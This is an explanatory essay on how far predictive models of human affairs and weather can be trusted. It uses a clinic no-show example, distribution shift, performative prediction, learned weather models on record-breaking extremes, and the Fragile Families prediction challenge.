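# How far AI models can be trusted to predict human affairs, and where their errors fall

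## What a predictive model learns, and why people are hard to predict

A predictive model is a computer program that uses recorded facts to estimate something unknown, usually in the future. Hospitals use such models to spot patients who may be getting worse, lenders to set interest rates, and schools to find pupils who may drop out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of people in the United States live in places that use risk scores to inform judges' decisions about defendants. A model can be a formula with three terms or a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text. Either kind learns only from past cases, and people then apply it to new ones.

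### Learning from past cases

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and it has records of 1,000 past appointments. Each record has some inputs, which statisticians call X, and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the patient missed the appointment and 0 if the patient came. In this simplified example, the only input is whether the patient had missed an appointment before. Patients with no earlier miss had 800 of the appointments and missed 80 of them, or 10%. Patients with an earlier miss had the other 200 and also missed 80, or 40%. The base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in the whole group, is 160 in 1,000, or 16%.

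The model consists of those two percentages. When a patient books, the program looks up the record and returns 10% or 40%. That figure is an estimate of E[Y|X], the average value of Y among cases with the same X. If the penalty for a forecast is the square of its error, predicting this average gives the lowest penalty on average.

Real models take more inputs. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts missed MRI scans at the University Hospital of Zurich from 14 inputs, including age, distance from the hospital and the patient's past no-show rate. Hardly any two patients match on all 14, so the model cannot simply look up the average for identical patients. Instead, it fits a rule that passes close to the recorded cases and uses that rule to estimate the cases between them.

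The rule also gives predictions for cases outside the range of the data. Suppose the clinic adds waiting time to its model, and its records cover only appointments booked up to eight weeks ahead, with the risk rising by two percentage points per week. Now somebody books a year ahead. A straight-line formula adds 104 points and returns a probability above 100%. A decision tree, which sorts cases into groups by yes-or-no questions, puts the patient in the group with the longest recorded waits and returns the rate for eight weeks. No evidence supports either answer, but only the first looks odd. The range and mix of situations in the records is the model's training distribution, and a case unlike any of them, such as this patient's, is an out-of-distribution input. Programmers can add a check that flags such cases, but fitting the model does not create one.

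### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, is an obvious but poor way to score a model. A program that predicts that every patient will turn up is right 84% of the time at this clinic. In *Prediction without intervention*, Flagel (2026) cites a review of 52 publications on missed appointments, with reported accuracies from 52% to 99.44%, and does not believe the highest figures.

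A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the patients given a 40% chance of missing an appointment, about 40% should miss it. Calibration is necessary, but it isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If 16% of all patients miss their appointments, a program that returns 16% for everybody is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the staff decide whom to phone.

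The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, and lower is better. For example, if four patients are given 10%, 10%, 40% and 40% chances of missing an appointment and only the third misses it, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.01, 0.36 and 0.16, which average 0.135. That figure means little on its own, so forecasters compare it with the score of a simple reference forecast. Forecasting 16% for every patient would have scored 0.196. Skill is the proportional improvement over the reference, here 1 − 0.135/0.196, or 0.31. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) lists this measure as the Brier skill score.

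The score on four patients is mostly luck. Over the full 1,000, the model scores 0.120 against 0.134 for the reference, a skill of only 0.11, even though both of its percentages are exactly right. The 0.120 is irreducible error, the error that would remain with the best possible model of the available inputs. It would be lower if the clinic also knew whose car had broken down.

Real models of missed appointments perform similarly. McMahon and colleagues measured the chance that a model gave a randomly chosen missed appointment a higher risk than a randomly chosen kept one. A coin toss would score 0.5. Their best model scored 0.65 on held-out records, while the clinic's two percentages would score 0.68. Such a model can still be useful, since the ten patients it ranked highest each week included nearly four no-shows, compared with fewer than two in a random ten.

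Forecasters state a range for totals. With 100 appointments a week in the usual mix, the clinic should see about 16 missed, with a 95% range of roughly 9 to 23. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. Here, the number of missed appointments should fall inside it in at least 95 weeks out of 100.

### Three ways for the cases to change

All of this assumes that next year's patients resemble last year's. Distribution shift is a change, between training and use, in the mix of cases or in how inputs relate to outcomes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes three kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but their relation to the outcome does not. In prior probability shift, the base rate of the outcome changes but the mix of inputs within each outcome does not. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome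 changes but the mix of inputs does not.

The table shows how the clinic's unchanged model performs under each of them. The skill figures compare it with a forecaster who knows the new base rate.

| Situation | Missed, clean record | Missed, earlier miss | Missed per 1,000: forecast / actual | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 10% of 800 | 40% of 200 | 160 / 160 | 0.120 | 0.11 |
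| New kinds of patient | 10% of 500 | 40% of 500 | 250 / 250 | 0.165 | 0.12 |
| Changed base rate | 20% of 750 | 60% of 250 | 175 / 300 | 0.198 | 0.06 |
| Same patients, new behaviour | 15% of 800 | 20% of 200 | 160 / 160 | 0.144 | −0.07 |

In the second row the clinic has taken over a neighbouring practice with many unreliable attenders. Every forecast is still right. The Brier score gets worse anyway, because there are more hard cases, which is a good reason not to compare Brier scores from two different populations. (Had the newcomers been unlike anyone on record, the forecasts themselves would have been guesses.)

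In the third row, a long bus strike has almost doubled the base rate. The model's estimates are now too low for everyone, though it still ranks patients in the right order. The true weekly total falls within the range of 9 to 23 only about one week in sixteen.

In the last row, the clinic has begun to charge for missed appointments but waives the charge the first time. Patients who have missed one before become careful, while patients with a clean record learn that they can miss one without being charged. The total number of missed appointments does not change, so a manager who watches the total sees nothing wrong, even though the model has become worse than no model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described how machine-learning systems in general fail when a previously reliable signal stops being reliable, and are poor at detecting that it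 has.

In real data, these kinds of shift occur together. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) offers measures for each but warns that they cannot prove which kind caused a drop in performance. In Zurich, the no-show rate varied between 12% and 22% over seven years. Prostate scans rose from 2–3% of appointments to nearly 10%. "None given" as the reason for the appointment, one of the model's strongest predictors, fell from around 14% of records to 5–6%. When McMahon and colleagues ran the model on live appointments, its ranking score fell from 0.65 to 0.61, which they attribute partly to these changes.

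### What people add

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority changes what people do, and so changes the outcome, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the rain. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone.

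People are also hard to predict because they respond to incentives, as the clinic's patients did to the fee, and live under rules, such as the fee itself, that somebody can change overnight. And they influence one another, which matters most when predicting totals. The range of 9 to 23 assumes that each patient decides alone. If the clinic books families in blocks of four who all come or all stay away, the expected total is still 16, but the actual total falls within that range in only about 62 weeks out of 100. This is because errors within a block no longer cancel out, even though each individual forecast is as accurate as before.

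Economists worked out the consequences for policy long before machine learning. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticised the use of large statistical models of the economy to choose between policies, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. The equations in such models summarise what households and firms did in the past, which depended on the policies they expected. A new policy therefore changes the equations, and a simulation that holds them fixed gives the wrong answer, however well the model forecasts the next quarter. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as though firms believed the credit to be permanent. Firms that expect it to end will hurry to buy while it lasts, and on Lucas's figures the effect of a frequent but always short-lived credit is about seven times as large. Lucas added that the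 critique mostly does not apply to short-term forecasting. The clinic manager makes the mistake Lucas described by using rates from the years when missing an appointment was free to estimate what the fee will bring in. The manager budgets for 80 fees per 1,000 appointments and collects 40.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

The clinic now uses its model to send a reminder to every patient with a forecast of 30% or more, which means everyone with an earlier miss. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (2025) describes a similar scheme at an English hospital trust, which bought a model from an American supplier and had its clerks phone the high-risk patients first. Suppose the clinic's reminders halve the rate of missed appointments among the patients who get them, from 40% to 20%. The 40% forecast, which was accurate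 when the clinic sent no reminders, is now too high.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named and formalized this situation. A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts, because people act on it. Textbook machine learning assumes a single fixed distribution D of inputs and outcomes. The paper instead uses D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, here the two percentages. Attendance depends on which model the clinic deploys, so the fair test of a model is its average error on D(θ), the data produced by using that model.

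The usual remedy for distribution shift is to refit the model on fresh data, but that fails here. After a year of reminders, the recorded no-show rate for patients who missed an earlier appointment is 20%. The refitted model predicts 20%, which is below the threshold, so the reminders stop and the rate climbs back to 40%. The next refit restores the reminders, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Flagel warns hospitals of the same problem. The better the outreach works, the weaker the recorded link between risk and outcome becomes, until someone refits the model and concludes that the risk factor no longer matters. Flagel proposes randomising who gets the outreach and keeping a record of it.

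The loop is endless because the threshold is sharp. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. Suppose the clinic scales its effort to the risk, so that each percentage point of forecast risk lowers the true rate by half a point from 40%. Then a forecast of 26.7% leads to a rate of 26.7%. Yearly refits also converge on this forecast, going from 40% to 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5% and so on. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that refitting settles down if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure meets some technical conditions.

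Even the clinic with the threshold can make calibrated forecasts, but they may be uninformative. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can always achieve calibration if they may randomise, whatever the effect of their forecasts. The clinic could toss a coin to choose a forecast of 29.9% or 30.1% for each patient with an earlier miss. Half would get reminders, the group would miss 30% of its appointments, and the average forecast would be 30%, but nobody would learn anything about any individual patient. Perdomo's construction also shows that a forecast can match outcomes on every such calibration test and explain none of the variation in them.

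Reminding patients who are predicted to miss an appointment makes the prediction less likely to come true. Acting on a prediction can also make it more likely to come true, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. Double-booking the slots of high-risk patients could have the same effect at a clinic, if those who do come find a queue and leave without being seen.

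The size of the effect varies a great deal in practice. Flagel reports two American trials that randomised reminder calls among high-risk patients. The calls cut missed appointments from 29.2% to 22.8% in one trial and from 36% to 33% in the other. In Zurich, the rates were 21.9% with calls and 22.0% without, and the caller reached only 158 of 274 patients. A clinic that calls everyone on its list cannot tell which of these results is closest to its own.

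### Two meanings of "opaque"

The clinic's model is simple enough that a clerk could copy it onto a card. Most models in use are harder to inspect, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two separate reasons. A model may be too complicated for any human to follow, like a neural network with millions of parameters, or its owner may keep it secret, however simple it is. Some models are both complicated and secret. If a complicated model is public, outsiders at least know which inputs it takes and can test it, but they may not even be able to run a secret one.

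Rudin argues that simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones on orderly tabular data. The Zurich results are consistent with this, since a plain logistic regression scored 0.63 at ranking patients and the best of the elaborate methods scored 0.65. Companies keep some models secret for business reasons. For example, more than 142 health care organisations use a proprietary model of missed appointments from Epic, an American company that sells hospital record systems. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) found limited evidence of how the model performs outside the data used to build it.

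External validation gets around both kinds of opacity. People who did not build the model test it at places or times other than those it was built on. They need the forecasts and the outcomes, but they don't have to read the code. Liu and colleagues explain that buyers should want this test because vendors usually develop a model on a different population from the buyer's, so the vendor's own figures may not hold for the buyer's population. A pass does not stay valid indefinitely, because hospitals' workflows and record-keeping keep changing after the test (*Validation is not enough*, 2026).

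The people who see the forecasts every day are left to catch the errors. A receptionist who spoke to a patient this morning may take the patient's name off the call list. This is an override, a human decision that departs from a model's recommendation. Whether overrides help on balance is part of a long debate over statistical and expert judgement. The questions to ask of any model that forecasts human affairs are how accurate it is, where its errors fall, and who can catch them.

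## Record-breaking weather: what a learned model does beyond its data

Weather does not react to forecasts, as Morgenstern noted, so it is the simplest place to study how a model behaves outside its training distribution. A model of an epidemic may fail near the turning point because people changed their behaviour, but that cannot explain a failed storm forecast. Learned weather models can also be compared with conventional forecasting programs, which solve equations of atmospheric motion that stay the same when the temperature passes its historical record.

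### How trees, networks and classifiers extrapolate

Suppose an electricity company uses a decision tree to predict demand from the day's temperature, and its records stop at 35 degrees. The tree sorts past days into groups, called leaves, and forecasts the average demand of the leaf a new day falls into. If the hottest leaf holds all days above 33 degrees, then 34, 40 and 50 degrees all get the same forecast, the average for recorded days between 33 and 35. A random forest averages many such trees, so it also cannot forecast demand higher than the highest on record.

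The most common neural networks build a curve out of straight pieces. Each unit of the network adds nothing below some threshold and a straight line above it. A very small network might compute electricity demand as 50 + 2 × max(0, T − 20) − max(0, T − 30), where T is the temperature. That gives 60 at 25 degrees and 75 at 35. The last bend is at 30 degrees, so beyond the data the forecast keeps rising by one unit per degree, to 85 at 45 degrees and 100 at 60. Real demand might level off once every air conditioner is running, or drop to zero in a power cut. Large weather models also contain other operations, such as rescaling values between layers, so researchers can't infer their behaviour from this rule and have to test it.

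Classifiers, which sort cases into categories, can be very confident about cases that resemble nothing in their training data. For example, suppose a program tells hail from rain by the strength of a radar echo. Its training data range from 40 to 60 units, and it computes the probability of hail as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = 0.5 × (echo − 50). An echo of 50 gives 50%, and an echo of 60 gives 99.3%. If a broken radar sends a reading of 200, the program returns a probability of hail with 32 nines after the decimal point. The formula measures how far a reading is from the boundary between hail and rain, and a reading can be far from that boundary simply because it is far from all the training data.

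Out-of-distribution detection is a separate check that compares a new case's inputs with the training inputs. It can test whether each value falls within the recorded range, and any sensible range check would catch the broken radar. It can also measure the distance to the nearest training cases. Another method is to train several models separately and flag the cases on which they disagree.

A flag only means that a case is unfamiliar, and the forecast for it may still be right. Weather models also take in so many numbers that almost every day is unusual in some respect, so a sensitive detector raises many false alarms. A detector that checks only inputs can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. When the clinic began to charge for missed appointments, for example, every patient on its list still looked ordinary. Such a detector can also miss extraordinary outcomes that develop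 from ordinary conditions, as most violent storms do.

### A model trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation by removing strong storms from a model's training data. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere a few hours at a time. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every moment from 1979 to 2015 when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and about a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other copies on the full data, and on data that kept the strong cyclones but had the same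 number of moments deleted at random.

They then gave all the models the conditions that preceded 20 Category 5 cyclones between 2018 and 2023. The copies trained on full or randomly thinned data forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The copies trained without strong cyclones did not forecast them well. When the forecast started a day before a storm reached 988 hectopascals, these copies had some skill for the first day, but then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply and the pressure barely fell below 980, whereas Category 5 storms in ERA5 fall below 970. When the forecast started a day after the storm had passed 988, these copies predicted that it would weaken.

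Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how such a failure would look to a forecaster. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Sun and colleagues ran five copies of the model, each trained separately without strong cyclones, from 51 slightly different starting points. Every run had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to about Category 3. Mukunda (2026) reports in a newspaper column, *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather*, that the model always predicted a Category 2. That is not quite right, but the forecasts were certainly far too low. The copies all had the direction wrong, so comparing them would not have warned a forecaster. In the early forecasts, the inputs probably would not have either, because the storm was still no stronger than many in the training data.

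The copies trained with data withheld did about as well as the others on everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so they would have passed a standard test of average accuracy.

In the same experiment, Sun and colleagues trained more copies of the model, removing strong cyclones from the data for only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These copies forecast that all the tested Category 5 storms in that basin would intensify, many of them to well below 970 hectopascals. So a model with global data can partly forecast a storm that is unprecedented in one place if it has data on similar storms elsewhere. All the copies also had data on deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Those storms draw their energy from a different process.

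### More than 200,000 broken records

Record-breaking weather is a natural version of the test that researchers create artificially by removing storms from a model's training data. By 2023, learned models already had better average scores than physics-based ones. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, note that GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, beat the leading physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures. Record-breaking days are so rare that they hardly affect these average scores.

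Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at record-breaking weather separately. For each cell of a global grid, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, these were exceeded by 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with the same event often counted in neighbouring cells. They compared GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

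Across all days in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking days, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast range, and its advantage was largest for the next few days. The learned models forecast too few records, and their temperatures were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Results for 2018 were similar. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compared the pattern to an "implicit ceiling" at the values already observed. Co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded in a 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) that physics-based models remain "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

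### The average of possible futures

In October 2026 several groups replied that much of this pattern would appear even if the models extrapolated perfectly. Two of the replies, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), start from how GraphCast and similar models learn. Each of these models issues a single forecast, and its developers trained it to minimize squared error or a similar penalty.

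Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 44 degrees, depending on whether cloud arrives, and the local record is 42. A forecast of 38 or 44 is equally likely to be exactly right or 6 degrees off, so its squared error averages 18. A forecast of 41 is 3 degrees off either way, so its squared error is 9. No other forecast does better, because the average squared error of a forecast f is (f − 41)² + 9. The ideal model by this measure therefore forecasts 41, a temperature that cannot occur tomorrow and is below the record, even though the record has a 50% chance of being broken.

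Such forecasts will include too few records, as Zhang and colleagues found. Van Velthoven and colleagues proved that the growing errors can arise in the same way. Suppose the possible temperatures are 37, 39, 43 and 45, all equally likely. The ideal forecast is again their mean, 41, and its errors cancel out over many such days. On the days that broke the record of 42, the temperature averages 44, so the forecast looks 3 degrees too low. On the days that broke it by more than 2 degrees, the same forecast looks 4 degrees too low. The error grows only because the selection of days has changed. If μ is the ideal mean forecast, Z the outcome and u the threshold, then E[μ − Z | Z > u] is negative, and raising u can only make it more negative or leave it unchanged.

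This explains the learned models' errors better than it explains why HRES did well. A single run of a physics model is one possible future, so in the two-outcome example it gives either 38 or 44. If it has no better information than the learned model, it gives 44 half the time, whether or not the day reaches 44. On days that do, its squared error averages 18, against 9 for the learned model's forecast of 41. By this reasoning, HRES should have had larger errors than the learned models on record days. Its errors were smaller, so something else must have helped it.

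The argument also does not undermine the FourCastNet experiment. Sun and colleagues trained all their copies of the model with the same penalty and tested them on the same storms, so neither averaging nor selection can explain the gap between the copies with strong cyclones in their training data and those without.

### False alarms and the choice of yardstick

Scoring forecasts only on record days helped HRES because it ignores false alarms. A program that forecast 44 degrees every day would have a perfect score on the days that reached 44. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on days when the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record, and HRES still performed better.

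A later paper that Zhang co-wrote, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), narrows the claim. It compares HRES with three learned models on the heat, cold and wind records of 2022. When only the days that set records were scored, HRES was generally best for all three kinds of record. When the score also counted false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all the learned models at longer lead times. HRES missed 47% of heat records, while Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft, missed 73%. But 65% of the heat records that HRES forecast did not happen, compared with 29% for Aurora. HRES forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, while Aurora forecast fewer than half the number that occurred.

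Neither score is neutral. One ignores false alarms, and the other can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Once Biegert and colleagues separated each model's information from its tendency to forecast too many or too few extremes, the models were roughly level, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. The better model then depends on what a user stands to lose. Messori and colleagues describe a study of another learned model, in which HRES was more valuable to users whose protection costs little compared with the damage, and the learned model was more valuable to users whose protection is expensive.

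HRES's other advantage came from the data used as the truth. Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with an estimate. One such estimate is ERA5, on which the learned models trained. Another is the European Centre's operational analysis, from which HRES starts each new forecast. Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with its own analysis in both of their set-ups. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the records that ERA5 shows for 2020 and measured the same two-day forecasts against both estimates. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error.

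| Model | Heat records, against ERA5 | Heat records, against the analysis | Wind records, against ERA5 | Wind records, against the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES ranks last by one estimate and first by the other. The ranking also reverses on days when both HRES and the learned model forecast a record, so selecting days by their outcome doesn't cause the reversal. For wind, HRES has the smallest error on observed records by both estimates, and the finding of Zhang and colleagues is best supported there.

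### Forecasts that give a range

To estimate the chance of a record, a forecaster needs the spread of possible outcomes rather than their average. Weather centres get it from an ensemble, a set of forecasts (the members) that start from slightly different conditions. If 20 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability is 40%. Since about 2024, learned models have also produced ensembles, and developers train these models to match the whole range of outcomes.

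Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google DeepMind's learned models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics ensemble on forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, even those issued 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

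Part of the gap arises because the physics ensemble's spread is too narrow for temperatures near the ground, a known fault that many weather services correct statistically before they publish. After a simple correction, only 9–16% of records exceeded every member's forecast, as good a result as WeatherNext 2's. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. Its Brier score for records three days ahead was 14% better than the raw physics ensemble's, while WeatherNext 2's was 24% better.

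These figures treat the operational analysis as the truth, and developers had fine-tuned both learned models on it. The analysis shows 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 shows 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the learned models lose most of their lead. Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, which give the fairest of the three comparisons. Every member of the learned ensembles forecast too low a temperature for 50–52% of the station records, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. The learned models still led, but by much less than in the headline figures.

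Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the advantage lasts when records fall by a wide margin. They compared four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with the physics ensemble on a coarser grid and up to ten days ahead. Two days ahead, all four did better on heat and cold records. Their error scores for the part of the forecast beyond the record were 18–34% lower for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. For heat, the scores were 55–62% lower at a margin of two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. Only 28 observations in the year reached that margin, and some may belong to the same heatwave.

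For wind, three of the four learned models were 16–19% better than the physics ensemble at the record, and the fourth was 29% worse. At a lead time of ten days and the widest margin beyond the record, two of those three, including WeatherNext 2, were about 5% worse than the ensemble. When scored against the operational analysis instead of ERA5, three of the four models generally lost their advantage for heat near the record and regained it only at wider margins.

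Much of the improvement for heat came from days on which no record fell. For WeatherNext 2, those days accounted for about 99% of the gain at the record itself, two days ahead. On days when a heat record did fall, its full forecasts were 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are useful because people stop heeding warnings that don't come true. But these results are less reassuring than the overall scores about whether a learned model will forecast a city's worst heatwave. For cold records that did occur, all four models had smaller errors than the physics ensemble at the widest margin.

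The October papers show that a learned model can forecast temperatures beyond the local record, and that its probabilities are often better than the physics ensemble's. Wessel and colleagues add that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. A local record is also a weaker test than the one Sun and colleagues set, because the training data include places like Seville, where 41 degrees is ordinary even though it would be a record in London.

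### Cyclones, heavy rain and the forecaster's part

Wessel and colleagues leave the question open for cyclones and extreme rain, because there may be too few events for the statistics that work for temperature. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 past cyclones. They could compare positions for 41 storms from 2025, and for about 90% of these, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual location a higher probability than the physics ensemble did. But WeatherNext 2's peak winds were too weak, while the physics ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference on average. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. This is also why the copies of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones could still forecast paths. Chalumeau and colleagues tested only storms that had occurred, so their results do not count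 cyclones that a model forecast but that never formed.

Mukunda writes that Google DeepMind's model outperformed almost every physics-based model in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, and also the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Official forecasters consult many models, so we cannot tell from the final errors how much their own judgement added. They can probably improve predictions of peak winds more than predictions of paths. A forecaster who knows that a model makes storms too weak can keep its predicted path and raise its predicted winds, much as the statistical correction widens the physics ensemble.

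Results are most mixed for rain. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal articles that compare learned and physics-based forecasts of extremes, but their search left out the October replies. In April 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the highest amount in the training data for the region, and GraphCast and the European Centre's learned model forecast it up to eight days ahead. Researchers attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, which fits what Sun and colleagues found when they removed a single ocean's cyclones from the training data. For the record rain in China's Henan province in July 2021, GraphCast placed the rain better than HRES did but underestimated the total, even when the forecast started as the rain began. Over Bangladesh, GraphCast had the smallest average error for rain one to three days ahead but produced more false alarms for extreme rain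 than the physics models.

The review found more consistent gains from combining learned and physics models. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers used Pangu-Weather to forecast the large-scale weather and fed the result into a regional physics model, which calculated the rainfall. The regional model gave useful warning of 400 millimetres of rain eight and a half days ahead with Pangu-Weather's forecast as its input, compared with three days ahead with a conventional global forecast.

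## Predicting individual lives: family surveys and population registers

There are no equations for a teenager's grades or a parent's job, so anyone predicting them has to learn from records of other people's lives. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can still use the equations of atmospheric motion when a learned model fails. Banks, landlords and doctors routinely make predictions about individual lives, as do agencies that score a child's risk of mistreatment. But researchers paid little attention to the accuracy of such predictions before the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest held in 2017.

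### The Fragile Families Challenge

The contest used an American study of about 4,900 children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. Researchers surveyed the families around the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Contestants received 12,942 pieces of information about each family from the child's first nine years and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's grade average, the child's "grit" (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training (Princeton SPIA, 2020). The organisers released the outcomes for half of the 4,242 families in the contest for training models and kept the rest for scoring.

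The usual score for such predictions is R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who forecasts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a family's outcome, ŷ is the model's forecast and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always forecasts the average scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, R² is the same as the Brier skill score with the base rate as the reference, so the clinic's model of missed appointments had an R² of 0.11.

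Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that none of the models built by 160 teams was very accurate. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the best R² scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. Because R² uses squared errors, even these scores overstate how much the models reduce the typical error. If grade averages typically differ from the mean by 0.7 points, the winning model's typical error is 0.7 × √(1 − 0.19), or 0.63 points. The winning models were only slightly more accurate than a four-variable linear regression designed by an expert in the field.

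R² is a harsh measure for rare events, though. *The InterModel Vigorish*, a paper on scoring yes-or-no forecasts, warns against comparing the contest's R² values across outcomes with different base rates. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives those rates as 21% for layoffs and 6% for evictions. If a model split families into two halves, one with three times the risk of the other, its layoff forecasts would be 31.5% and 10.5%, and its R² would be 0.07. Its eviction forecasts would be 9% and 3%, and its R² would be only 0.016, although it would sort families equally well in both cases. A housing charity with few places might still find the eviction forecasts useful.

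Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. This can happen even if no recognisable type of family is especially hard to predict. When the inputs contain little information about an outcome, every sensible model forecasts close to the average, so all of them are badly wrong about the same unusual children. If all the forecasts lie between 2.5 and 3.2, for example, every technique will be far off for a student whose grade average turns out to be 1.25, and the researchers could identify that student only after seeing the grades.

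Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said at the time that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variables, and that it was too early to know which. In much of the later work, researchers try to tell these two explanations apart.

### Hundreds of outcomes, thousands of models

Six outcomes are few, and the organisers might have happened to choose hard ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, therefore used the same study to predict nearly every outcome they sensibly could at age 15. They started with 1,616 survey variables, added 41 composite scales and two outcomes from the contest, and dropped 1,175 that did not suit the method, such as questions that interviewers asked only some families. That left 484 outcomes, from household income and honours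 classes to whether the interviewer found the home dark inside.

For each outcome they tried up to 15,160 models, combining two ways of rescaling the data, ten ways of selecting up to 50 inputs and 17 kinds of model, and varying the settings. With so many attempts, the best score on any group of families is partly luck, so they used some families to choose the best method and others to score it. They used 2,121 families, half the sample, and have kept the other half untouched for a final check.

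The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the winning method did no better than predicting the average for everyone. For five outcomes the contest also covered, the scores were close to those of the contest's winners, so the automated procedure was probably not much worse than teams that worked on a single outcome.

Cantrell and colleagues then compared each winner with a simple regression on the single input most closely related to the outcome. They define skill as the winner's R² minus the regression's, which is a tougher test than a comparison with the average. The median skill was 0.01, and it was only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The simple regression did better for 31% of outcomes, because with so few families the researchers could not reliably tell which of their thousands of models was best.

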